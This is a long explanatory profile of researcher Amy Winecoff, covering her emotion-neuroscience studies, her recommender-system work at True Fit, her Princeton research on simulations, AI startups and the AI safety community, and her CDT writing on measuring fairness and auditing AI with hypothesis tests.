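# Amy Winecoff: her career and work, from psychology and neuroscience to AI governance

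## How did a neuroscience researcher come to build recommender systems?

Amy Winecoff is an American researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and online platforms. Since March 2026 she has been Senior Technologist at Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI). Her job is to lead and contribute to the technical side of the institute's work on platform governance and competition policy, according to its *KGI welcomes Amy Winecoff as Senior Technologist* (2026). Her doctorate is in psychology and neuroscience. Between working in a university laboratory and at policy institutes, she spent about four years in industry. For nearly three of those years she built recommender systems, the software that predicts which items a person will want and shows those first.

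Winecoff's curriculum vitae dates her degrees and posts as far as Princeton University, and KGI's announcement supplies the rest.

| When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | North Carolina State University | BA in visual arts applications |
| 2014 | Duke University | PhD in psychology and neuroscience |
| July 2014 to July 2016 | Bard College | Assistant professor of psychology |
| August 2016 to November 2017 | Charles River Analytics | Research scientist |
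| November 2017 to January 2020 | True Fit | Senior data scientist |
| January to September 2020 | Chewy | Senior data scientist |
| From October 2020 | Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) | Research fellow |
| After Princeton | Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Researcher on AI governance |
| From March 2026 | KGI | Senior Technologist |

### Emotion and value in the brain

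In the summer of 2007, the year she finished her art degree, Winecoff came to Duke as a research assistant to Scott Huettel, who works in neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain values things. She stayed for her doctorate. In her 2014 dissertation, *Domain-General Affect*, she argued that people's reactions to emotional scenes, to rewards and to other people draw on the same psychological and neural mechanisms.

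According to the theory behind this, the mind assembles an emotion such as fear from general ingredients. One is core affect, a bodily feeling that varies in pleasantness and intensity. The other is conceptualization, how a person interprets that feeling based on past learning and present goals. If these ingredients are general, a brain region that tracks the value of money or snacks should also track how pleasant a picture feels. A psychiatric disorder that disturbs a person's response to food, for example, should also disturb their response to people. Winecoff tested the first prediction on healthy volunteers and the second on women with a present or past diagnosis of anorexia nervosa.

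The brain region she cared most about was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a small area at the front of the brain, between the eyes. Two groups of scientists had come to different views of it. Neuroeconomists had found that its activity rises with the value a person places on a reward, almost whatever the reward is. Researchers on emotion had found it active when people calmed a negative feeling, which suggested that the vmPFC does the calming.

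Unpleasant pictures cannot easily show whether the vmPFC exerts emotional control or registers value, because a person who succeeds in calming disgust also feels better, so control and value rise together. Damping down the nice feeling from a pleasant picture also takes control, but it leaves the person feeling less good. In that case, vmPFC activity should rise if the region exerts the control and fall if it registers value.

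Winecoff, Huettel and four colleagues ran that test in "Ventromedial prefrontal cortex encodes emotional value", which appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in July 2013 and became the second chapter of the dissertation. They used a new sample of 31 adults aged 19 to 40 and a second sample from an experiment they had already published, with 22 younger adults and 20 people aged 59 to 73.

Before going into the scanner, participants practised a technique called reappraisal. They learned to look at a scene as an objective observer would, or to imagine that it had nothing to do with them. In the scanner, each trial then went like this (the timings are those of the first sample):

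1. A pleasant, unpleasant or neutral photograph appeared for two seconds.
2. A cue appeared under it for two more seconds, telling the participant either to experience the feeling naturally or to detach from it.
3. The photograph vanished and the participant went on following the cue for eight seconds.
4. The participant rated how positive or negative they now felt.

Each person in the first sample saw 125 photographs, 25 for each combination of picture and instruction. (Neutral pictures came only with the instruction to experience them.)

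The instruction to detach moved people's ratings closer to neutral. In the first sample, pleasant pictures averaged 6.3 when people let themselves feel their emotions and 5.1 when they detached, close to the 5.0 average for neutral pictures. The average for unpleasant pictures rose from 2.2 to 3.4 when people detached. The second sample's ratings were very similar.

In both samples, the vmPFC was more active while people enjoyed pleasant pictures than while they detached from them, as the value account predicts. Its activity also rose with the rating a person gave on each trial, as long as the person wasn't trying to detach. Areas toward the sides of the prefrontal cortex became more active during detachment, and Winecoff suggests that these areas regulate emotion.

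The design is good, and the main result held up in a second group, which was not true of many imaging studies at the time. Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. If the value account is right, vmPFC activity should also rise when people calm an unpleasant feeling, because they end up feeling less bad. But the dissertation lists no vmPFC peak for that comparison in either sample, so the evidence comes mainly from the pleasant pictures. During detachment, vmPFC activity did not follow the ratings at all. Winecoff suggests that either the ratings had clustered so closely around neutral that there was little variation to follow, or the brain had started to encode value somewhere else. She says the data can't show which explanation is right.

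In what the dissertation calls a strong test, vmPFC activity on a given trial still helped to predict the rating after the model had accounted for the instruction and the picture's usual effect on viewers. However, the result only just met the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance, at p = 0.046. The model as described also has no term for the individual participant, so it seems to treat some 8,000 trials from 73 people as independent, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

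The university's news release, Duke Today's *Brain Sets Prices With Emotional Value* (2013), opened with a buyer falling in love with a new car, but nobody in the experiment bought or priced anything. The link to prices depends on other laboratories' findings that the same brain region responds when people value snacks or money. "Emotions appear to be relying on the same value system," Winecoff said in the release. The word "appear" seems about right because each data point in the scans averaged over a block of tissue roughly four millimetres across, and two signals in the same block may come from different neurons.

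Her work on anorexia followed the second prediction. *The functional significance of shyness in anorexia nervosa* (Winecoff, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) compared 17 women who were ill, 17 who had regained weight and 18 who had never had the disorder. Women in the first two groups reported poorer social skills. Harm avoidance, a temperament marked by worry and caution, statistically accounted for the link between eating symptoms and social difficulty. Of its components, only shyness with strangers did so independently. Her dissertation attributes 46 per cent of the link to harm avoidance and calls this full mediation, because what remained was no longer statistically significant. With only 52 women, however, that result does not show that nothing remained. All the measures also came from the same period of each woman's life, so they cannot show whether shyness contributes to the disorder or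 results from it.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Both studies depended on asking people about themselves. Winecoff later explained why in Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology*. She said that no single objective measure, including a brain signal, can establish that someone is sad. Sadness is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to choose something observable to stand for it. That measure is called an operationalization. Winecoff sometimes asked people to rate how sad a picture made them feel on a scale of one to five. At other times she asked which of two pictures they felt more positively about.

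Validity is how well a measure captures the construct it stands for. Winecoff gives the example of measuring a teacher's quality. It is easy to ask students how much they like their teachers, but a teacher who shows films all the time may score very well. Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it. A measure can have one without the other. For example, someone who hates admitting to sadness might answer "two" to the same picture every time, which would give the researcher a very reliable but poor measure of sadness.

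The 2013 experiment shows how hard this is in practice. The experimenters trained participants to detach from pictures, cued them to do so, and then asked how they felt. They encouraged honest answers, but Winecoff acknowledges in the dissertation that the goal of changing the feeling was clear. A participant who gave a near-neutral rating could therefore have felt calmer or just given the expected answer. The scans help somewhat, since a drop in vmPFC activity is hard to fake. But part of the reason for interpreting that drop as a loss of pleasure is that it accompanied lower ratings.

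The photographs came from a standard set that thousands of earlier viewers had rated. The new participants' ratings agreed well with the old ones, with a correlation of 0.79 when people didn't hold back their feelings, so the scale measures something that people share. It is less certain that it measures the feeling itself, because people also know which pictures they are supposed to find nice.

In Winecoff's anorexia research, social skill was the construct that was hard to define. In her dissertation, she measured it with part of a 50-item questionnaire about autistic traits. The questionnaire's designers had divided it into five scores, but a later statistical analysis favoured three, and Winecoff used three. This choice didn't affect the women's answers, but it slightly changed which questions counted towards "social skills".

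### From the laboratory to online shops

After her doctorate, Winecoff spent two years at Bard College in New York State, where she ran an undergraduate research laboratory and taught ten courses in subjects including neuroscience, abnormal psychology and research methods. She then left academia for Charles River Analytics, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that built prototypes for government agencies. According to a speaker's biography from Princeton CITP, in this period she developed machine learning models to explain and predict human behaviour for clients such as the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA.

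Winecoff calls her route indirect. In the Siegel Family Endowment interview, she says that after deciding against an academic career she still wanted to use her statistics, and that the teams she joined turned out to need someone who knew machine learning. She had never studied it, but brain imaging had given her years of practice with large, messy data sets that contain a weak signal and a lot of noise, so the move was easier for her than for many others. A model that predicts someone's rating of a photograph from the photograph's known properties, an instruction and a noisy brain measurement is fairly similar to a model that predicts whether a shopper will want a skirt.

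In industry, Winecoff found that few people in data science shared her background in social science, though the people who build machine learning models decide much of what a technology becomes. She said many of her colleagues cared about users and preventing harm but lacked the disciplinary background to find the best approaches. She decided she could act as "an interpreter between these two fields".

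Winecoff's main chance to build recommender systems came at True Fit, a Boston company that supplies online clothing retailers with recommendations. Part of its business was suggesting sizes to customers, using data on how clothes had fitted previous buyers. Winecoff worked on style, and led a team of three data scientists through the launch of a style recommendation product.

Haurin (2019), in *Style recommendations from data scientists*, reports Winecoff's explanation of why style is difficult for a recommender system. A film service such as Netflix can learn a person's taste from the many things they have watched lately, but people buy only a few pairs of trousers at a time. With so little purchase history, True Fit relied on the clothes themselves. Its software broke each garment down into fifty traits, which made it easier to find others in a similar style.

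That leaves open what "similar" means. Suppose a shopper is looking at a long blue skirt, and the catalogue has two others that each match it on forty-nine traits out of fifty. One is green and the other is short. A program that counts matching traits will score them equally, but most shoppers will prefer one of them. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give colour and length, and Winecoff thought psychologists had better ways of finding out than guessing.

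So she designed an online experiment. Participants saw a piece of clothing and learned that it was out of stock. They then chose a replacement from two alternatives, each of which differed from the original in one respect, such as colour, pattern or skirt length. A participant who chose a skirt in a different colour over one of a different length gave up colour to keep length. From many such choices, the researchers could work out which traits matter most when people judge similarity, and use the results to fine-tune the mathematical recommendations.

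The method is close to the one she had used to study emotion, where she asked people to choose between two pictures. It asks shoppers to make a decision like those they already face, rather than to rate similarity with a number, which few have tried to do. Like any operationalization, it risks measuring something other than what was intended. It uses willingness to accept a substitute as a proxy for similarity, but a shopper may accept the black version because black goes with everything, even if it looks little like the original. Haurin's article describes the design but gives no results, so it doesn't show how much the experiment improved the recommendations.

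Six months later, Winecoff, Brasoveanu and colleagues (2019) presented a paper on the same problem in Copenhagen at RecSys, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on recommender systems. *Users in the loop* describes what its subtitle calls "a psychologically-informed approach to similar item retrieval", the task of starting from one item and searching the catalogue for the items most like it. The title mentions users because the standard of success should come from them. A system can return garments that are close by its own measure but that a person would not call alike, and a test that uses only that measure will not catch the mistake. In a later talk at Princeton CITP, Winecoff argued more generally that machine learning research had concentrated on mathematical and computational questions, and that old ideas from psychology and behavioural research could improve how people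 build and evaluate machine learning systems.

She also worked on other ways to evaluate recommenders. At a fashion workshop at the same conference, she and four co-authors presented a paper on "offline" evaluation, which means testing a system on stored data before any customer uses it. Another 2019 paper, "Recommendation or discrimination?", by Rinat Khaziev, Winecoff and three others, proposed a way to quantify distribution parity, a kind of fairness, in information retrieval systems.

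In January 2020 she moved to Chewy, an online pet shop, where she worked until September and built a system that recommended products based on what owners reported about their pets' characteristics and health.

By then her interest had begun to shift from the models to the companies building them. She told the Siegel Family Endowment that when her teams ran into ethical difficulties, the trouble was more often organisational than technical. A data scientist might see a risk and want to reduce it, but if the company had no process for raising such concerns during product development, it was unclear how that person could act on it. She was also frustrated with academic remedies, which drew on deep theory but took little account of how companies work. To use them, a team would have had to spend a long time reading, or rebuild the mathematics from several papers, in the middle of a development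 cycle.

This is one practitioner's recollection of a few workplaces, and she describes no specific incident that an outsider could check. It also fits her training rather well, since a social scientist is likely to pay more attention to organisations, and less to code, than an engineer would. A fellowship at Princeton, which began in October 2020, gave her time to investigate it by asking many more people at many more companies what pressures they were under.

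## What did she study at Princeton about AI and the people who make it?

Winecoff's first two Princeton papers, both from 2021, were about recommender systems. She wrote them with Eli Lucherini, Matthew Sun and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has written a lot about exaggerated claims for AI. They were interested in effects that build up over a long time. One possible effect is a filter bubble, in which a system keeps showing someone more of what they already like until their interests narrow. Such effects are hard to observe directly because much of the data belongs to companies that don't share it, and experiments on real users raise ethical problems. Many researchers therefore simulate them in software.

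### Simulations as experiments

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source software package of the same name for building such worlds. It supplies simulated users, items such as films, and a recommendation algorithm. A list of numbers describes each user's tastes, and a matching list describes each item's attributes. To score an item for a user, the default method multiplies each taste by the corresponding attribute and adds up the results. If a user's tastes are 0.9 for comedy and 0.1 for war, a film with values of 0.8 for comedy and 0.5 for war scores 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77. The software stores users' real tastes separately from the algorithm's estimates of them.

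In each round, the algorithm uses its guesses to predict scores and shows every user a set of items. The users choose according to their real tastes, the algorithm updates its guesses, and the software records whatever the researcher wants to measure. A simple simulation takes three lines of code.

The team found that 12 of 15 earlier simulation studies had used custom software, which makes it hard to know whether a surprising result comes from the theory or from a programming choice. They also rebuilt two of the studies from their published descriptions alone. This took months of trial and error and gave them the best example in their second paper.

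At Princeton, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argued in *Simulation as Experiment* that researchers should hold simulations of recommender systems to the standards of laboratory experiments. Some simulations have to copy a real place. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps that imitated its currents, to find out what a proposed dam would do. The dam would not have improved the water supply and would have done great ecological harm. Other simulations leave out almost everything to isolate one cause. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation looks nothing like a real town, but it shows that a simple preference for similar neighbours can be enough to divide one. A simulation of this kind works like an experiment, so other researchers need to know exactly what it measured and how.

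Winecoff and her co-authors thought many recommender simulations failed this test. They compared four studies of filter bubbles. Two attributed the bubbles to the algorithms and two to the users' own habits. But some of the studies measured whether one person's choices became more alike over time, while others measured whether different people's choices did. Both conclusions can be right, because in one of the simulations, recommendations stopped individuals from narrowing their range while making users more similar to each other.

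The example from their own replication is more worrying. In 2018 Allison Chaney and two colleagues had compared ordinary algorithms with an ideal one based on everyone's real tastes. To measure how alike users' choices were, they paired each user with a similar user, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people choose ten items each and five are the same, the overlap is 5 out of 15, or a third. Chaney's team paired users who were similar according to the algorithm. Winecoff's team at first misread this and paired users whose real tastes were similar. The difference was one line of code among hundreds, but it changed the conclusion. Every algorithm made users more alike than the ideal one did by Chaney's measure, but two made them less alike by the other measure.

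An algorithm shows similar things to people it considers similar, so pairs chosen on that basis will overlap a lot. The ideal algorithm does the same for people who really are similar. Neither measure is wrong, but the claim that recommendations make people alike means little unless it specifies which people are being compared.

The paper recommends that researchers share their code and agree on a few core measures, which they would report even when they add new ones. That would make studies much easier to compare, but it wouldn't make the measures valid. If everyone had used Chaney's from the start, their results might have agreed and nobody would have noticed the other interpretation.

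Winecoff also worked with real data. In *Upvotes?* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff analysed 155 million comments from 55 political forums on Reddit, some of which let users vote comments up or down. They found the most demagogic discussion, which pits a good "us" against a bad "them", in forums with no voting. Those forums may differ in other ways, so adding votes might not improve them.

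### What founders mean by "AI"

In industry, Winecoff had come to think that how companies were organised often got in the way of good intentions. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) studied institutional pressure, which comes from outside an organisation when investors, clients, regulators and peers expect it to behave in an accepted way. Startups feel this pressure strongly because they can't last long without other people's money and approval.

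Winecoff interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups. Seven of the entrepreneurs worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. She asked all of them about the ethics of their companies and what they meant by "AI", and most of them about funding.

She and her Princeton colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins interpreted the answers using five responses to institutional pressure described by the organisational theorist Christine Oliver. An organisation can acquiesce and do what people expect, compromise between conflicting demands, or openly defy them. It can also avoid them, for instance by hiding that it doesn't conform. The most active of the five is manipulation, where the organisation tries to take control of the pressure itself.

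The two researchers used abductive analysis, which moves between existing theory and surprises in the data until an explanation fits both. They began with 11 transcripts and labelled passages using the speakers' own words. One founder had compared venture capital to rocket fuel, which is right for very few businesses, so they used "rocket fuel" as a label. They grouped the labels, compared the groups with the theory and settled on five themes, including hype and regulation. Then they looked for those themes in all 23 transcripts.

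The paper cites 13 of the 23 for the view that "AI" has no precise technical meaning and mainly serves to impress investors and clients. "It's just a buzz word," one said. Founders resented competitors who used the label for unimpressive software, but admitted marketing themselves the same way. Few could give a concrete example of what the label had gained them, though one suggested that investors' junior staff are afraid of turning down the next Lyft and having to explain it to their boss five years later.

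The paper's title comes from a complaint about accuracy. One founder said outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90 per cent. If a model fell short with three guesses, the company could give it five and report that result, because people see a nine and don't ask what it measures. "People just have artificial concepts of what's good and what's bad," the founder said. Another founder used more varied data so that his model would work in more situations, but this made him look worse than competitors who used easier data. An accuracy score is a way to measure quality, and the funders in these cases preferred a poor measure.

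Winecoff and Watkins call this concealment, which is a form of avoidance in Oliver's scheme. The company seems to conform but works differently inside. Founders also defied expectations when they could. One company put extensive scientific references on its website, although most marketers thought the references wouldn't sell the product. Several founders avoided venture capital, and some of them chose crowdfunding because it let them keep control.

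Most founders welcomed privacy law. But of those who discussed approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, all but one found it legally or financially burdensome. Winecoff and Watkins suggest that companies take rules more seriously when the rules match values they already hold. They also offer a more mundane explanation, which seems at least as good. Privacy rules apply to everyone in much the same way, whereas FDA approval varies from case to case and requires a lot of money and expertise.

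All of this depends on what founders said about themselves. The paper portrays companies that exaggerate in public but try to keep high scientific standards in private. The exaggeration is easier to believe, because people don't often invent embarrassing admissions. A founder with sloppy methods would probably claim to be rigorous too, and the researchers did not inspect anyone's models. One interview even casts doubt on the high standards. Before the company had collected any data, its chief technology officer had decided that simple methods wouldn't be accurate enough and that it needed deep learning, which uses large neural networks. The investors, who come across as rather gullible, didn't get to give their side.

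The study also can't show how common any of this is. Its volunteers came partly through the researchers' own contacts, and Winecoff and Watkins say their results don't generalise to all AI founders. They hadn't reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new ideas. They also didn't measure how often two people would label the same passage the same way, arguing that this check doesn't suit interpretive research, where researchers settle on labels through discussion. Many qualitative researchers agree, but it is quite a change for someone trained in experimental psychology. The study's strength is showing how the pressure works at some companies, and the story about three guesses and five does that better than a survey could.

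For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer later asked similar questions of 26 people in the United States whose job was AI ethics. Winecoff had moved to CDT by the time the paper appeared. The interviewees had little authority over their companies' products. They had the most success when they could present a change as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and other concerns tended to lose out. Ahlawat and colleagues think regulation might help. Their evidence partly supports this, because new laws would let ethics staff make more compliance arguments, but only on the subjects the laws cover.

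### The AI safety community

Winecoff also took part in a project, begun in 2022, about people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mona Wang asked how this community forms and what social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain it.

Winecoff and her co-authors treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the set of practices it uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. People with these views pay particular attention to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival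 or long-term prospects.

The research was qualitative. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his company collapsed. They went on to analyse four sites where the community recruits people and produces ideas:

- **Web forums and career advice.** People post research without peer review, and others build on it quickly. The careers site 80,000 Hours lists jobs and recommends causes that are important, tractable and neglected.
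- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and what it might do.
- **Research papers.** These turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
- **Prize competitions.** Cash prizes draw people into working on the community's questions.

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical computer science student who wants to behave ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads the forums in the evening. One community has supplied the reading, the career plan and much of the research, without anyone having to deceive the student.

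Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one coherent community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. The researchers expect the community's ideas to keep influencing public debate because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP announced a talk on this work and on a second project by the same group, about the daily work of people in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values.

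"Coherent" may be too strong. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer questioned 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided than outsiders might think. That doesn't refute the paper, since people can argue in the same way and still reach different answers. The interviewer even asked them for their "inside view", their own model of the world without deference to others, which is a habit typical of this community. But the paper also says the community's members have "clearly-defined shared values", which is harder to defend. Ahmed told Overthink that the community is very divided on regulation, and that she had met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

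The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. The paper openly leaves out the researchers and activists usually grouped as AI ethics, who focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. But they also have conferences, funders and favourite books. Without a similar study of them, it is hard to know which of the four sites make AI safety unusual and which are common to new fields.

The paper's own route to publication is a good example. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday that collected work on power that had struggled to get published. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, called the utopian vision behind the pursuit of superhuman AI "so wrong, it's not even worth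 saying it's wrong". Earlier reviewers may well have been unfair to this work, and none of this makes the paper mistaken. Still, a sociologist could describe the special issue much as Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety.

Explaining how a belief spreads also doesn't show whether it is true. The paper presents understanding the culture as crucial to evaluating its claims, and that is partly right. If a hundred forecasters have read the same books and each other's posts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements would be. But finding out whether an AI system could escape human control requires examining the arguments and the systems. Knowing who funded a study doesn't show whether its findings are true either. A gift from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of a former head of Google, helped to pay for Winecoff's startup study, but that is no reason to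 doubt what the founders told her.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the paper on the culture behind much of today's AI research and policymaking. Ahmed says the paper partly inspired Washington Post reporting on AI safety groups at universities. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with the people the paper describes, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find.

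Later work has taken up questions that the First Monday paper left open. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety very simply, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include studies of biased hiring software and much of AI ethics. They point out that the definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk. That fits the earlier paper rather well, because it treats "AI safety" as the name of a particular group of people as well as a subject.

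Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the unstated assumptions behind beliefs about existential risk from AI. They argue that attention should move from the worst possible outcome to how society uses and organises AI. Their review comes closer to testing the claims, although a speculative risk can still be worth preparing for. In 2026, AI safety and AI ethics still compete for money and public attention, and the links between them are fragile.

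AI safety has grown a great deal. Ahmed told Overthink that people in the field could no longer call it neglected, because so much money was going into it. Some of the paper's concerns now also appear in journalism about the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals, and describes a protest against the AI race outside the office of the AI company Anthropic. The First Monday paper is probably best read as a description of the community when it was smaller.

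Winecoff does not seem to have published her own view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and her curriculum vitae from about 2023 lists no work on the question. Ahmed, speaking for herself, has been much more outspoken. She told Overthink, for example, that leading figures in AI safety never have to discuss what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong.

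## What did she argue at CDT about measuring, auditing and documenting AI?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington that has worked for civil rights and civil liberties online since 1994. In 2023 it launched its AI Governance Lab to give practical advice on building, using and governing AI systems, according to CDT's *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*. Winecoff had joined as AI Governance Fellow by March 2024, and a more recent biography, Tech Policy Press' *Amy Winecoff*, describes her as a researcher there. Her main co-author was Miranda Bogen, the lab's founding director, who had guided work on responsible AI at Meta, according to ITIF's *Miranda Bogen*.

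Winecoff told the Siegel Family Endowment that the lab hoped to recommend evidence-based practices that suited the constraints of working in a technology company. Much of her own work at the lab examined how to tell whether a system that a company calls fair really is fair.

### Measuring fairness

In 2024 Winecoff and Bogen published "Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements" in response to the launch of the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the standards agency NIST that had a chance to shape how companies test AI. They argued that fairness and explainability are constructs, like the sadness Winecoff once tried to measure, so a company that reports a fairness score needs to show that the score is valid and reliable.

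Winecoff gave the Siegel Family Endowment an example of how this goes wrong. A fairness benchmark is a set of test items meant to measure how fair a model's outputs are. One item might give a language model a sentence about someone cooking dinner for the children, with a gap for the person. If the model gives "mother" a higher probability than "father", it may have picked up a stereotype. But Su Lin Blodgett and her colleagues found that many benchmark items don't test a plausible stereotype. In one, a civil servant is either a "bureaucrat" or a "bee keeper" at heart. There is no common stereotype contrasting the two, so the probabilities the model gives them are irrelevant to fairness.

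Items like this can also distort the score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of sentences and counts how often a model chooses the supposedly stereotyped one. Eighty pairs are sensible, and 20 are like the bee keeper item, with "bureaucrat" as the stereotyped answer. An unbiased model would split the sensible pairs evenly, 40 to 40, but it might choose "bureaucrat" and its equivalents all 20 times because those words fit the sentences better. It would then score 60 instead of 50 and look biased.

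Winecoff calls looking for such obvious failures a "sniff test". It takes little effort and is worth doing, but a benchmark that passes can still fail to predict how a model will treat people. Reliability is also a problem, because a language model's answers can change a lot when someone slightly rewords the prompt, and many evaluations ignore this. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel complains that almost no benchmark separates signal from noise. The general argument has since gained support in machine learning, where *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) takes much the same position.

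Accuracy looks easier to measure than fairness because it only requires counting right answers. Winecoff gives the example of software that screens CVs. An auditor could check whether it is equally accurate for men and women, or whether employers who used it were equally likely to hire men and women, and the two checks can give different results. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The software makes ten mistakes in each group, so it is 90 per cent accurate for both. But it passes 60 men and 40 women, because all its mistakes about men let unqualified applicants through and all its mistakes about women reject qualified ones.

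Even this doesn't show who gets hired. The interface may put some names where employers rarely look, or other companies' software may change the results. Accuracy is therefore only a proxy for what happens to applicants, and Winecoff wants auditors to look beyond the model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly argues that people often treat benchmarks as a proxy for real-world usefulness without enough evidence.

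Outcomes are harder to interpret, though, because hiring also depends on who applied and how the interviews went. A gap between the hiring rates of men and women doesn't show that the software caused it. And by the time an auditor can count the hires, some people have already missed out on jobs they should have gotten. Auditors probably need both measures.

### What a significance test can tell an auditor

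An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system or its effects against a stated standard. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, classifies assessments by how broad their questions are and how independent the assessors are. A broad assessment may discover harms nobody expected, while a narrow one, such as comparing a single number with a threshold, is easier to act on. For example, the Gender Shades study compared how often commercial systems misjudged gender from faces across genders and skin tones. Its researchers credit this narrow approach with getting three major companies to reduce the disparities substantially.

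Winecoff contributed to Bogen's report and wrote a companion brief, *Hypothesis Testing for AI Audits*. Even a tool that treats men and women alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each, and hypothesis testing helps an auditor judge whether a gap is more than chance. The auditor assumes there is no real difference (the null hypothesis) and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

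In an invented example, a hiring tool selects 100 of 500 men (20 per cent) and 80 of 500 women (16 per cent).

1. Together, the tool selected 180 of 1,000 people, or 18 per cent. Under the null hypothesis, this is the best estimate of the rate for both groups.
2. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap, is √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.0243.
3. The real gap is 0.04. Dividing it by 0.0243 gives a z-score of about 1.65.
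4. A z-score at least that far from zero, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.10.

Chance would produce such a gap about one time in ten, so the result isn't significant. If ten times as many people applied and the percentages stayed the same, the standard error would shrink to 0.0077, z would rise to about 5.2, and p would fall to about one in five million.

The gap is four percentage points in both cases, and only the sample size differs, so the first result doesn't prove that the tool is fair. If the tool does favour men by four points, a test on 500 men and 500 women will miss it more than six times in ten, which means a company could make a clean result more likely by asking for a small audit.

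Reporting the range of gaps that fit the data is more informative. In the small audit, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 0.8-point advantage for women to an 8.8-point advantage for men, so the data fit both a fair tool and a very unfair one. In the large audit, the interval runs from a 2.5-point to a 5.5-point advantage for men.

Significance doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to matter, either. With 50,000 men and 50,000 women, a gap of only half a percentage point would be significant at these selection rates. Significance also doesn't show what caused the gap, whether it is illegal, or whether selection was the right thing to measure.

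US employment testers often use another threshold, under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of another's. The invented tool just passes, because 16 is exactly 80 per cent of 20. It would have failed if it had selected one fewer woman in the small audit. It still passes in the large audit, even though chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. Bogen warns that thresholds like 0.8 and 0.05 may not be meaningful and can give people artificial confidence. She recommends that evaluators decide before running the test what result would worry them.

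That advice also protects against p-hacking, in which someone keeps adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. An auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons on a perfectly fair tool has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Someone who wants to find no gap can also choose the comparison that looks best.

Statistics may not settle a dispute even when both sides are careful. Bogen describes how Upstart, a lending company, and its outside monitor disagreed about how to tell whether the company could use an equally accurate model that put fewer people at a disadvantage. Their dispute was about how to treat statistical uncertainty, and they reached an impasse.

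Winecoff's concern with measurement also matters beyond statistics, because people can be left without protection when discrimination against them is hard to measure. A New York City law requires independent audits of automated hiring tools for some kinds of discrimination. According to an account in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), advocates who asked why the law left out disability were told that it would be too hard to measure.

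### Auditors and the lesson of Enron

An auditor also needs to be willing to report bad news. Winecoff told the Siegel Family Endowment that companies want audits to be good, cheap and fast, but can rarely have all three. The industry has no agreed standard for what counts as an audit, so buyers struggle to judge quality. Competition from quicker auditors then pushes thorough ones to cut corners, a danger she calls a "race to the bottom". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also found no consensus on how to perform these audits, and a significant risk that their quality would vary.

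Two audits of hiring software, both described by Bogen, show how much the terms of an audit can differ. HireVue hired the auditing company ORCAA, then made people accept a legal agreement before they could read the results. The report didn't disclose how much influence HireVue had over the presentation of the findings. Another company, pymetrics, paid for its audit in advance through a research grant to the auditors' university. The auditors published the contract and the budget, and pymetrics could not edit their findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to apparent conflicts of interest, so even good terms may not remove suspicion of paid auditors.

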